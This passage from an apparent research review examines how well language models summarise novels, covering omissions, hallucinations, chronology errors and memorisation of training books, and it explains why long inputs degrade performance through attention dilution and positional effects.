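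The length of the summaries explains part of the differences. Qwen 2.5 (7b) wrote nine sentences about an average of 32 chapters, and each sentence matched more than four chapters. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered nearly as many chapters as the editors in two thirds as many sentences. Llama 4 Scout wrote the most but still skipped 35 per cent of the chapters. It could also waste space by repeating itself. In one summary of *Carmilla*, Sheridan Le Fanu's vampire story, it wrote twice near the end that vampires become fascinated with particular people and use patience and cunning to reach them.

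A skipped chapter need not be a mistake. In *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, one of the 150 novels, Captain Nemo spends a chapter explaining how his submarine runs on electricity, and few readers would miss it in a plot summary. A summary can also cover a chapter without including what matters in it, because one matching event is enough for the chapter to count as covered. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* that says only that Darcy hands Elizabeth a letter covers that chapter, even if it omits what the letter reveals about Wickham. The percentages also do not show whether people and models skip the same chapters. GPT 5.4's 17 per cent therefore doesn't prove that it leaves out fewer important events than Wikipedia's editors. But the model is unlikely to be ignoring long stretches of the novels, because it would then skip far more chapters.

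Sentences that match no chapter are only a rough guide to hallucination, because in the Wikipedia summaries they often give background that the novel does not state, such as the year in which it is set. In the models' summaries, 5 to 7 per cent of sentences matched no chapter when the model had the full text, and 23 to 24 per cent when it had only the title. Many of the unmatched sentences in the title-only summaries are invented, especially in those by smaller models. When GLM 4 had only the title of *Carmilla*, it gave the heroine an aunt called Mrs Grose and a friend called Miles, which are the names of the housekeeper and the boy in *The Turn of the Screw*. When it also had Wikipedia's guidelines, it used names from *Dracula* and *The Woman in White*.

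The low share with the full text is encouraging, but this measure detects invented scenes better than false details in real ones. For example, a sentence that has the wrong character strike a blow may still match the chapter where the fight occurs.

### The order of events

The researchers call their measure of order linearity. For each chapter in turn, they list the numbers of the summary sentences that match it. Suppose a novel has four chapters and its summary has four sentences. If chapter 1 matches sentence 1, chapter 2 matches sentence 3, chapter 3 matches sentence 2, and chapter 4 matches sentence 4, the list is 1, 3, 2, 4.

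They then compare the list with the same numbers in ascending order, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. The list's four numbers form six pairs, of which five are in the right order and one is reversed, because 3 comes before 2. Tau is the number of pairs in order minus the number reversed, divided by the total, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. It ranges from 1 for a summary that follows the chapter order exactly to −1 for one that goes through the chapters backwards.

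The Wikipedia summaries average 0.70, so good summaries often depart from the order of the chapters. The one for *Carmilla*, for example, lists Carmilla's odd habits in a single sentence, while the novel reveals them gradually. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.62. GLM 4 and Qwen 2.5 (7b) scored lowest, at 0.40 and 0.35.

The summaries strayed from chapter order mostly when the prompt gave only the novel's title. Averaged over the models, linearity was 0.62 or 0.63 with the full text and 0.47 or 0.50 without it. With the full text, only Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4, the two oldest models in the group, were consistently less linear than Wikipedia's editors, so the newer models followed the order of the chapters about as closely as the editors did.

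But linearity detects chronology errors poorly. It compares a summary with the order in which events appear in the novel, so a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* loses points for correctly placing Wickham's attempt to elope with Darcy's sister before the main story.

A single mistake also barely changes the score. *LongNovel* creates chronology errors for its test by having a model swap two key events in a sound summary. If a summary has 38 sentences, one for each of 38 chapters, swapping two events that are ten sentences apart reverses 19 of the 703 pairs. Linearity falls only from 1 to 0.95, though a reader would probably find the summary badly confused.

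Some chronology errors don't affect the linearity score. In one of Qwen 2.5's full-text summaries of *Carmilla*, the narrator, Laura, sees a figure in her bedroom and learns the next day that it was a young woman from that night's carriage accident. In the novel, Laura sees the figure when she is six, and the accident happens about twelve years later. The summary mentions the two events in the right order, so omitting the years between them doesn't change its score.

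*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests order more directly, using narrative passages and models newer than GPT 5.4. The models had to say how pairs of events in a passage relate in time. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna got 44 per cent of the before-and-after pairs right when the passage told the events in order, and 28 per cent when it told the later event first. The Gemini model fell from 45 to 21 per cent. The scores are probably so low partly because the models could also choose other relations, such as overlap. But on the reversed pairs, about three quarters of the wrong answers by GPT-6-Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek matched the order in which the passage told the events.

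The drop may be partly due to how the test presents the events. The prompt lists them, and Gemini's accuracy collapsed whenever the list contradicted the true order, regardless of the order in which the passage told them. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the list's order from that of the passage's. For the strongest models, the hardest cases were flashbacks in which the list also put the later event first. Even so, models from late 2026 can apparently still confuse the order of events within a single passage. Splitting a novel into chapters would not prevent such a mistake.

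### The weight of the ending

The matches also show whether summaries draw more on the beginning or the end of a book. *Attention Flows* gives each matched chapter a position from 0, the start of the novel, to 1, the end. An evenly spread summary would average 0.50. The Wikipedia summaries average 0.54, the full-text summaries by models 0.56 or 0.57, and the title-only summaries 0.53.

The difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is only one chapter in a novel of 32, but these averages don't show where in the novels the matches fall. When the researchers plotted the matches along the length of the novels, the editors' were spread fairly evenly, while those of GPT 5.4 and Qwen 2.5 rose sharply in the final part. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, with Llama 4 Scout the exception. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave extra space to beginnings.

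Kim and colleagues' readers had complained about the same emphasis on endings in 2024, but only in a handful of summaries. The evidence from 150 novels is much stronger. Having the full text made the models less like people in this emphasis, although it made them more like people in coverage and order. Larger models emphasised endings more than smaller ones did, so the weakness persisted in the better models.

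One possible cause is the layout of the prompt. Both full-text prompts put the novel before the request for a summary, so the final chapter is closest to the request, although one prompt has Wikipedia's guidelines in between. Putting the request first would test this, but the researchers did not try it. They did examine the attention weights of one small model, which a later section discusses.

Whether the emphasis on endings is a fault depends on the book and the purpose of the summary. Endings resolve much of the plot, and the editors also favour them slightly. But someone who wants to remember how a quarrel began in chapter 3 will find a summary less useful if much of it covers the last few chapters.

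### Main points and details

The Wikipedia summaries show which chapters people consider worth mentioning, but not which facts a good answer should contain. Deng and colleagues listed those facts for 16 recent novels. Their test, HAMLET, measures the accuracy of models' answers, as described in the section on readers' checks, and also what the answers leave out.

The researchers cut each novel into pieces of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o arrange the facts in each piece into two trees, one for the plot and one for themes and other matters of interpretation. Each tree has main points as roots, supporting points as branches and details as leaves. GPT-4o then checked the trees and removed 22 per cent of the facts as inaccurate, subjective or trivial.

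For each tree, GPT-4o wrote a question asking for a summary of its contents. One question about James Patterson's *Holmes Is Missing* asks for a detailed account of what happens to Holmes at a bar, his encounter with a woman named Callie Brett, and several later developments. HAMLET therefore tests how well a model summarizes a single passage when its prompt contains the whole novel.

The table shows the share of the plot facts that each model's answers included.

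| Model | Main points | Supporting events | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 56% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 56% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 54% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 46% | 19% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, included nearly as many main points as the largest ones but fewer supporting events and details. For the questions about themes, the models included on average 85 per cent of the main points, 50 per cent of the supporting points and 17 per cent of the details.

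A plot tree contains 28 facts on average, 16 of them details. A readable summary of such a short passage would drop many of these details, so leaving out three quarters of them is less serious than it sounds. The missing supporting events are more worrying, because the questions were meant to elicit them. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the share of facts it included, so short answers do not seem to be the main cause. But they did not test the models on the passages alone, so one can't tell how many of the missing facts the models would have left out even without the rest of the novel.

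Position in the book made some difference. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Part of the novel | All plot facts included | Plot details included |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 40% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 38% | 22% |
| Third fifth | 40% | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 39% | 23% |
| Last fifth | 47% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries included 53 per cent of the plot facts from the last fifth of the text, but only 41 to 44 per cent of those from the other parts. Deng and colleagues describe this as a weakness in the middle of the text, but coverage of the first fifth was hardly better.

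A model that summarises a whole novel may write more about the ending because it judges the ending more important. In HAMLET, the question specifies the events, yet the models still gave fuller answers about the last part of the book. This suggests that they could use the end of the text more easily, although the final chapters may also have contained facts that were easier to recall.

HAMLET's results on hallucination are harder to interpret. Of the sentences that failed its accuracy check, 95 per cent added information that was not in the passage, and only 5 per cent misstated what the passage said. Deng and colleagues conclude that models tend to produce plausible but unfounded content. But the check can reject a true sentence if its support is elsewhere in the novel, so some of the added information may be correct. This may also explain why only 27 per cent of the sentences about the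 plot that matched none of the listed facts passed the check. The real rate of invention is probably lower than these figures suggest, but it is impossible to say by how much.

These six models date from 2024, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. On a smaller set of questions, Deng and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason first. For the reasoning version, the share of facts included was about seven percentage points lower, but the share of sentences that passed the accuracy check was about 13 points higher. A model can therefore be more accurate and still leave out more, though two models are too few to show what reasoning does in general.

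### The three errors in summaries of *Carmilla*

*Attention Flows* prints all the summaries of *Carmilla*, so readers can check them for hallucinations, omissions and chronology errors. In the novella, a carriage accident brings a girl called Carmilla to the castle where Laura lives with her father. Laura falls ill. A family friend, General Spielsdorf, recognises Carmilla as Millarca, the vampire who killed his niece Bertha. He attacks her in a ruined chapel, but she escapes. The men then find her tomb nearby and destroy her.

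GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two summaries from the full text, and all four put these events in the right order. The summaries' mistakes are small. For example, one of GPT 5.4's has the General arrive unexpectedly and join Laura and her father on their trip to the ruins. In the novel, they meet him on the road, as GPT 5.4's other full-text summary says.

The omissions are a little more serious. Given the full text, each model produced one summary that leaves out the deaths of young women in the neighbourhood, an early sign of the danger to Laura. Wikipedia's summary and both models' title-only summaries mention these deaths, so the models had apparently learned about them in training. The omission therefore looks like a poor choice of what to include rather than a failure to find the information.

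Smaller models from 2026 made plainer errors with the full text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that the General had left Carmilla in Laura's care, but Carmilla's mother did. It also put the violent chapel confrontation after the discovery of the vampire's body. In the summary by Qwen 3.5 (35b), Laura discovers an old portrait resembling Carmilla after the General's story, but in the novel the portrait arrives before Laura falls ill. Qwen 3.5 (9b) gave the General's dead niece the name of her killer, Millarca. The older GLM 4 left the vampire's destruction out of one of its summaries.

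*Carmilla* is short and famous, so it is an easy test for a model with a window of more than 500,000 tokens. The smaller models' errors show that hallucinations and chronology errors can occur even when a book is far from filling the window. The good results of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less informative about long novels. In summaries of long novels, both models cover about as many chapters as Wikipedia's editors and, when given the full text, follow the order of the chapters about as closely. They therefore probably do not often omit large parts of a novel or scramble its plot. Their summaries could still contain wrong names, misplaced scenes and missing events like those in the *Carmilla* summaries, which someone who knows the book would have to look for.

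## Reading a novel versus remembering it

A model can write a decent summary of *Carmilla* without being given the text, because the novella and much of what people have written about it were probably in its training data. A good summary of a famous novel is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text in its prompt. If it made poor use of the middle third of *Pride and Prejudice*, it could fill the gap with what it memorised in training, and the user would have no reason to suspect a problem. The same model might fail on the middle of a novel that wasn't in its training data.

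A model can also add memorised details that are not in the supplied text. Its summary of an abridged edition may include scenes from the full one. It may also add details from a different book. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on passages from books with a character's name removed. When the models guessed wrong, they gave names from memorised books about a third more often than names from books they had not memorised. The effect is modest, but GLM 4 made the same kind of mistake when it put characters from *The Turn of the Screw* into *Carmilla*.

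### How much of a book a model can store

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books was stored word for word in 14 models. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

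The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.1 per cent. This is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to get 50 tokens in a row right. Even if it gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing the whole sequence (0.9⁵⁰). As a check, they tried books that came out after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

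The table shows how much of five books lay within memorised passages for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had stored the most.

| Book | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| The first *Harry Potter* novel | 96% |
| *1984* | nearly all |
| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books were less than 2 per cent memorised. The amount memorised depends as much on the model as on the book. Two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had stored only 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the whole *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from the first few words of the opening chapter.

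Commercial models also store long stretches of some books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 77 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 10 per cent or less in most experiments. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which further trained GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, found similar variation. The longest memorised passage from Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* was about five times as long as the longest from Sally Rooney's *Normal People*.

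A model can know a novel's plot without storing its sentences. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, it reproduced no long passage but wrote its own version of the opening, with the correct characters, monsters and forest setting. This knowledge is enough for a summary, and it can come from reviews and study guides as well as from the book. The figures for word-for-word storage therefore understate what models know about novels.

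### Answering questions without the book

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) measured this broader knowledge with 2,305 human-written questions about 89 novels, most of them well known. The models answered the questions with and without the text. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice version.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with the novel | 71.8% | 66.8% |
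| Multiple choice, without it | 60.9% | 51.8% |
| Written answers, with the novel | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| Written answers, without it | 34.3% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 scored 71.8 per cent on the multiple-choice questions when it had the novel, and only 11 points less when it didn't. Anyone who saw only the first score would greatly overestimate how much GPT-4 had got from the text. Some of its correct answers with the novel may also have come from memory. Many of the novels were too long for GPT-4's window of 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off their endings, and GPT-4 could only guess or remember the answers to questions about those endings.

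Models remember the main plot better than small details. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because films, reviews and fan writing repeat the plot but leave out the details, so the plot appears many times in training data. If so, memory helps most with plot summaries, the task people most often use to judge whether a model has understood a novel.

These models are old, and newer ones may well have memorised more. Cooper and colleagues compared Llama models of similar size and found that the later versions had usually memorised more of a given book.

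### Twenty-five classics, from memory and from the text

Fu and colleagues compared summaries that models wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text. They chose 25 classics that were certainly in the models' training data. Most are novels, but some are plays, such as *Hamlet*, or poems, such as *The Divine Comedy*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of every book from the title and author, and five from a prompt that included the full text but not the title or author.

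The researchers then paired each of the five memory summaries with each of the five full-text summaries, making 25 pairs per book. A judge, again GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a pair 1 point if the memory summary was more complete, −1 if the full-text summary was, and 0 if they were equal. A book's total could range from −25 to 25.

The full text usually did better. The average score was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. Four books differed clearly from the rest.

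| Book | Score (positive means memory won) |
|---|---|
| *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* | 19 to 25 for Gemini's summaries, −3 to −25 for GPT-4.1's |
| *Ulysses* | Positive for most combinations of writer and judge |
| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | Above 20 for some combinations |

The scores do not quite support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that remembering is sometimes better than reading, mainly because the judge compared the summaries for completeness, not correctness. It was given two summaries without the book. If a summary of *The Count of Monte Cristo* written from memory contained an invented duel, the judge would probably count the duel as an event that the other summary had missed. The researchers read some of the summaries of the four books and generally agreed with the judges, but they don't report how many errors the summaries contained.

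The totals also record how often one kind of summary won, not by how much. A score of 25 could mean that the memory summaries were far richer, or that each had one more subplot. Judge models sometimes favour a text because of its position, but the published prompt always puts the memory summary first, and the researchers do not mention swapping the order. The results depended on the judge too, since GPT-4.1 rated memory summaries more favourably than Gemini did, whichever model had written them.

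### Why memory won on four books

Fu and colleagues suggest that, for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, writing from memory avoids models' known tendency to neglect the middle of a long text. This is plausible for a book of some 600,000 tokens, but they did not test it, which would have required checking whether the events missing from the full-text summaries came mostly from the middle. The layout of the prompt is another possible cause, since the request came before the novel, far from where the model started to write.

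Length can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor result on *Hamlet*, since the play has about 30,000 words and takes up a few per cent of a million-token window. GPT-4.1 did better with the text of the play than without it, so the problem was particular to Gemini.

Part of the explanation for *The Divine Comedy* is that some of Gemini's full-text summaries were incomplete, although they had not reached the output limit. Fu and colleagues think this may be because Gemini tended to go through a book chapter by chapter, and the poem has a hundred cantos. A summary that stopped partway through Purgatory would lose to almost any that reached Paradise. Leaving out part of the poem is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the model had trouble understanding the cantos it covered.

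*Ulysses* is the most interesting case because much of it is hard to follow, and readers have spent a century explaining what happens in it. A model that writes from memory can draw on those explanations, which may well be better than what a model can work out from Joyce's text. Nobody has tested this explanation either. The models do not seem to recite existing summaries, though. *Attention Flows* measured how many word sequences models' title-only summaries shared with Wikipedia's. On a scale from 0 to 100, the title-only summaries scored under 4, compared with about 1 for Wikipedia summaries of two different novels.

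Even when the full-text summaries were better, the models had produced them from both the text and memory. The full-text prompt told the models to ignore what they already knew, but that does not remove the knowledge, and Elizabeth Bennet's name identifies the novel as surely as its title does. The result therefore shows that having the book helps even when a model knows it well, but not how the model would do with a book it did not know.

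### New, obscure, synthetic and altered books

Using new books, as Karpinska and colleagues did for NoCha, is the cleanest way to keep memory out of a test. The studies of memorisation support this, since neither found any story text from novels published after a model's training. But newer models can train on these books, and those of late 2026 may already have trained on most of the original NoCha novels, or at least on reviews of them. Copyright also stops the makers of such a test from sharing the texts. If a new novel belongs to an old series, a model may have trained on earlier books with many of the same characters. Unpublished books, such as the five serials that Saifullah and colleagues used, stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't check the results.

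Hamilton and colleagues relied on obscure old books, which are free and easy to share, and the low figures for most of the 200 books suggest that models store little of the average book. However, anyone can download the texts from Project Gutenberg, so developers have very probably trained on them. This may matter less than expected. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) tested models on claims about Project Gutenberg novels and report that possible exposure in training did not affect the results of the models they started from. One of those models scored only 28 per cent on their test, and 76 per cent after they trained it on similar claims.

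Researchers can check whether a model is answering from memory by asking the questions without the book. In *LongBench v2* (2024), a multiple-choice test on long documents of many kinds, most models scored between 25 and 30 per cent without the documents, about the same as guessing. They did best on the groups of tasks that used novels, documents or computer code they might have seen in training. This check can miss what a model would recall only when given some of the text. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of *Beloved* instead of 50, the share of the novel found to be memorised rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. Similarly, a model that can't answer a question from the title alone might recall the answer when given the preceding chapter.

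Synthetic stories, such as the six that GPT-4o mini wrote for Yeh and colleagues, avoid the risk that a model has already read the book. But a model that writes a story draws on the books it was trained on, and may produce a familiar plot with new names. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) gives a small example of such borrowing. Of 50 questions that a model wrote for a reading test called DROP, nine paraphrased questions that people had already written for it. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem, and inventing a novel is a different task from writing a question. The greater weakness of machine-written stories is probably that they are too easy. A model may not produce the hidden clues and slow changes of heart that make a novel like *Middlemarch* hard to summarise, so a good score on its stories may not carry over to real novels.

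Altered texts keep the real novel but disguise it. *∞Bench* (2024) replaces important names, including those of the main characters, with unrelated ones in both the novels and the reference answers. *WHODUNIT* (2025) does the same to detective stories, to test whether a model works out who the culprit is or simply remembers. In one version, every character gets a name from *Harry Potter*. This may create a new problem, because models know that book so well that the names could lead them to bring in facts about Hogwarts. *Beyond Math* (2024) compares milder and stronger disguises for Sheldon and Amy, who become Andrew and Sally in one version and Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang in another.

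Changing the names leaves the plot and most of the sentences unchanged, so a model may still recognise the novel. Anyone who knows *Murder on the Orient Express* would recognise a train stuck in the snow and a passenger with twelve stab wounds, whatever the detective was called. Replacing names can also damage a story. One of Agatha Christie's clues is a handkerchief with the letter H, which belongs to a princess called Natalia, whose initial looks like an H in Russian. The clue would make no sense if the software renamed her Charlotte.

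Changing the events would be a stricter test. If someone rewrote the novel so that one passenger committed the murder alone, a summary that still named the whole group as the murderers would show that the model had relied on its memory and not the text. But the rewriter would have to change every clue that points to the group, because a careful reader could reasonably reach the original answer from any that remained.

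## Why longer input makes models worse

In several of the tests on novels, models did worse when the prompt contained more of the book than the task required. Researchers have proposed various causes, which they mostly test with artificial prompts, such as one fact hidden among unrelated essays, so that they can lengthen the text without changing the question. But most of these experiments only count right and wrong answers, so few show whether a cause leads to hallucinations, omissions or chronology errors.

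### Diluted attention

A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights over the text. The head gives every token a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, n is the number of tokens, and exp(s) means e (about 2.718) to the power s. The weights add up to 1 however long the text is.

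Suppose one token matters and scores 10, while the others score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 3,699), or 86 per cent of the weight, in a chapter of 3,700 tokens. In a novel of 150,000 tokens, it gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 149,999), or 13 per cent, because there are forty times as many irrelevant tokens, each with a tiny weight. To get back to 86 per cent, the relevant token would need a score of 13.7. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap in scores needed to keep the same share grows with the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the text adds about 0.7 to it.

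In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that some dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token can have a weight above exp(δ) / n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. They also measured δ in two small Gemma models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. A gap of 10 is therefore high but realistic. A head with a gap of 14.8 could still put about 95 per cent of its weight on one token in a 150,000-token novel, so the sharpest heads could largely avoid dilution at that length.

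Real models are more complex than the example in other ways too. A relevant scene has hundreds of tokens, and later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can also filter out what irrelevant tokens contribute, so that dilution hardly changes its output. However, the rest of a novel does not score zero, and a head that picks out one quarrel between two sisters will probably also give high scores to their other quarrels.

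Many attention heads also put much of their weight on a few tokens that carry little information, called attention sinks, which leaves less for the rest of the text. Some developers have changed the attention mechanism to address such problems. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the changes in Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, work.

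*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution directly, using a small model (0.6 billion parameters) trained to pick out the document in its prompt that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right one accounted for 91 per cent of the output of an important attention layer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it accounted for 1 per cent. At 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33 per cent of the queries, but the model named it for only 19 per cent. The layer evidently lost some of the heads' information when it combined their results.

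On the HotpotQA queries, the model's accuracy fell from 97.0 per cent with 500 documents to 0.5 per cent with 10,000. The accuracy of a conventional search program, which processes each document separately and so never attends to a long text, fell only from 99.0 to 79.5 per cent. When the researchers made the model's later layers ignore all but the 256 most promising documents, its accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to 78.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that diluted attention caused most of the drop in this small model.

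The evidence about larger models is weaker. On another set of queries, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent, but the search program's score fell almost as far, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent. The larger collection contained many more documents that nearly answered each query, so the task itself was much harder.

### One model's attention to the chapters of a novel

In a small experiment on real novels, *Attention Flows* recorded the attention weights of Qwen 3.5 (9b) while the model summarised the four books whose Wikipedia summaries people had matched to chapters by hand. For each sentence the model wrote, the researchers found the chapter that received the most weight and checked whether the sentence described it. They used only eight of the model's layers because the others have a form of attention that needs less computation but is hard to trace back to particular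 passages.

| Novel | Chapters | Match with a plain request | Match with Wikipedia's guidelines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86% | 95% |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75% | 79% |
| *Kim* | 15 | 41% | 70% |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25% | 33% |

The model usually gave the most weight to the right chapter in *Carmilla* but not in *Rookwood*, as dilution would predict. The figures for *Rookwood* are still above chance, and its 51 chapters include more wrong ones to choose from. The number of chapters does not fully explain the ranking, since *Kim* has the fewest and comes third. The wording of the request also made a surprisingly large difference. Adding Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries raised the match for *Kim* by 29 points, although it made the prompt slightly longer.

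The researchers suggest that misdirected attention may contribute to failures in summaries. This is plausible, but they did not check whether sentences with misdirected attention contained more errors. The errors could also cause the misdirected attention, because a vague or invented sentence has no correct chapter to match. Qwen 3.5 (9b) skipped more chapters than any other model in the study, so the result may not apply to the leading models. The match rates also do not explain why summaries give so much space to endings, because they do not show how attention was distributed across the book.

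### The beginning, the middle and the end

The accuracy of 2023 models depended heavily on where the answer appeared in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models real questions from Google users, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and varied the position of the only passage that contained the answer. Most models did best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1 per cent when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with none. The prompts with 20 passages fitted into a window of about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of one chapter.

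People still often cite this study to explain why models miss things in long texts, as Fu and colleagues did for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. But later tests have not consistently found the same pattern. *HELMET* (2024), which covers prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally did best with text near the end. In long prompts, they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 almost always find a single fact, even when the context window is full. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the pattern varies with the model, the input length and the task.

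The U shape has two main explanations. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces it to the design of the models, including the connections that carry information about each token from one layer to the next. Another paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), puts more weight on training. In its experiments, tasks requiring information from far back favoured the beginning of a text, tasks requiring recent information favoured the end, and a mixture produced the U. Both explanations may be partly right. If training matters, developers can change the pattern, which might be why it differs so much between models.

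When models are given a whole novel, the evidence suggests that they omit the least from the end. In Deng and colleagues' test, models included more of the plot facts from the last fifth of a book than from any other part, which is the clearest link between position and omission. They did no worse on the middle than on the beginning.

Users can easily change the position of their request. Liu and colleagues found that putting the question both before and after a long list of random codes made models almost perfect at looking up a code. Repeating the question made little difference when the models answered questions from Wikipedia passages, which are closer to a novel.

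### Questions that share no words with the answer

Many search tests are easy because the question repeats words from the hidden fact. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this clue. In one example, the researchers took text made up of snippets from ten books and inserted a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. They then asked which character had been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The researchers tried 58 pairs of facts and questions, placing each fact at 26 positions in five texts.

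| Model | Base score, up to 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 81.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 75.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 77.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

The base scores are slightly inflated because they count each question's best result across three short lengths. The drop is still large, and 32,000 tokens is only about a quarter of an average novel. GPT-4o mini, which Story Ribbons used for most of its work, lost nearly half of its score at 4,000 tokens, or roughly one chapter, so splitting a novel into chapters would not have avoided the problem.

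Further tests with Llama 3.3 70B show how much the shared words help. At 32,000 tokens, the model was right 98.5 per cent of the time when the question mentioned the opera house, 56.2 per cent when it mentioned Dresden, and 25.9 per cent when the link took two steps, as with a question about the state of Saxony. Offering four names to choose from raised the last two figures to 93.1 and 87.2 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model could evidently use the hidden fact once a name in the question helped it find that fact.

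Words that appear in both the question and the text can also mislead a model. GPT-4o kept at least 85 per cent of its base score on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, but only up to 1,000 when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the key word from the question. Novels contain many irrelevant passages that share words with the question. If someone asks when Elizabeth begins to love Darcy, both names appear throughout the book, while the scenes that matter may never use the word "love".

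To separate the effect of length from that of position, Modarressi and colleagues kept the fact within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened only the text before it. On the two-step questions, scores fell as the text grew, wherever the fact was within those 2,000 tokens. The distance between the fact and the question had not changed, so the added text must have caused the drop.

Models also did worse when the hidden sentence mentioned the opera house before Yuki. The researchers attribute this to models processing each token using only the text before it, so the internal record of "Semper Opera House" cannot include Yuki's name, which comes later. Novels often describe people before naming them, as with the pale boy who turns out to be Draco Malfoy, and the same limitation might make such characters harder to identify.

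NoLiMa also shows that synthetic search scores can mislead. By similar standards, Llama 3.1 70B handles 32,000 tokens on RULER, a popular collection of such tests, but only 2,000 on NoLiMa. Reasoning before answering helped but did not solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9 per cent on short texts to 31.1 per cent at 32,000 tokens. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

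### Filler with nothing to distract the model

Longer input can make a model worse at solving a problem even when it can find all the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. With about 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in solving the problems was 24.2 per cent lower than with short prompts.

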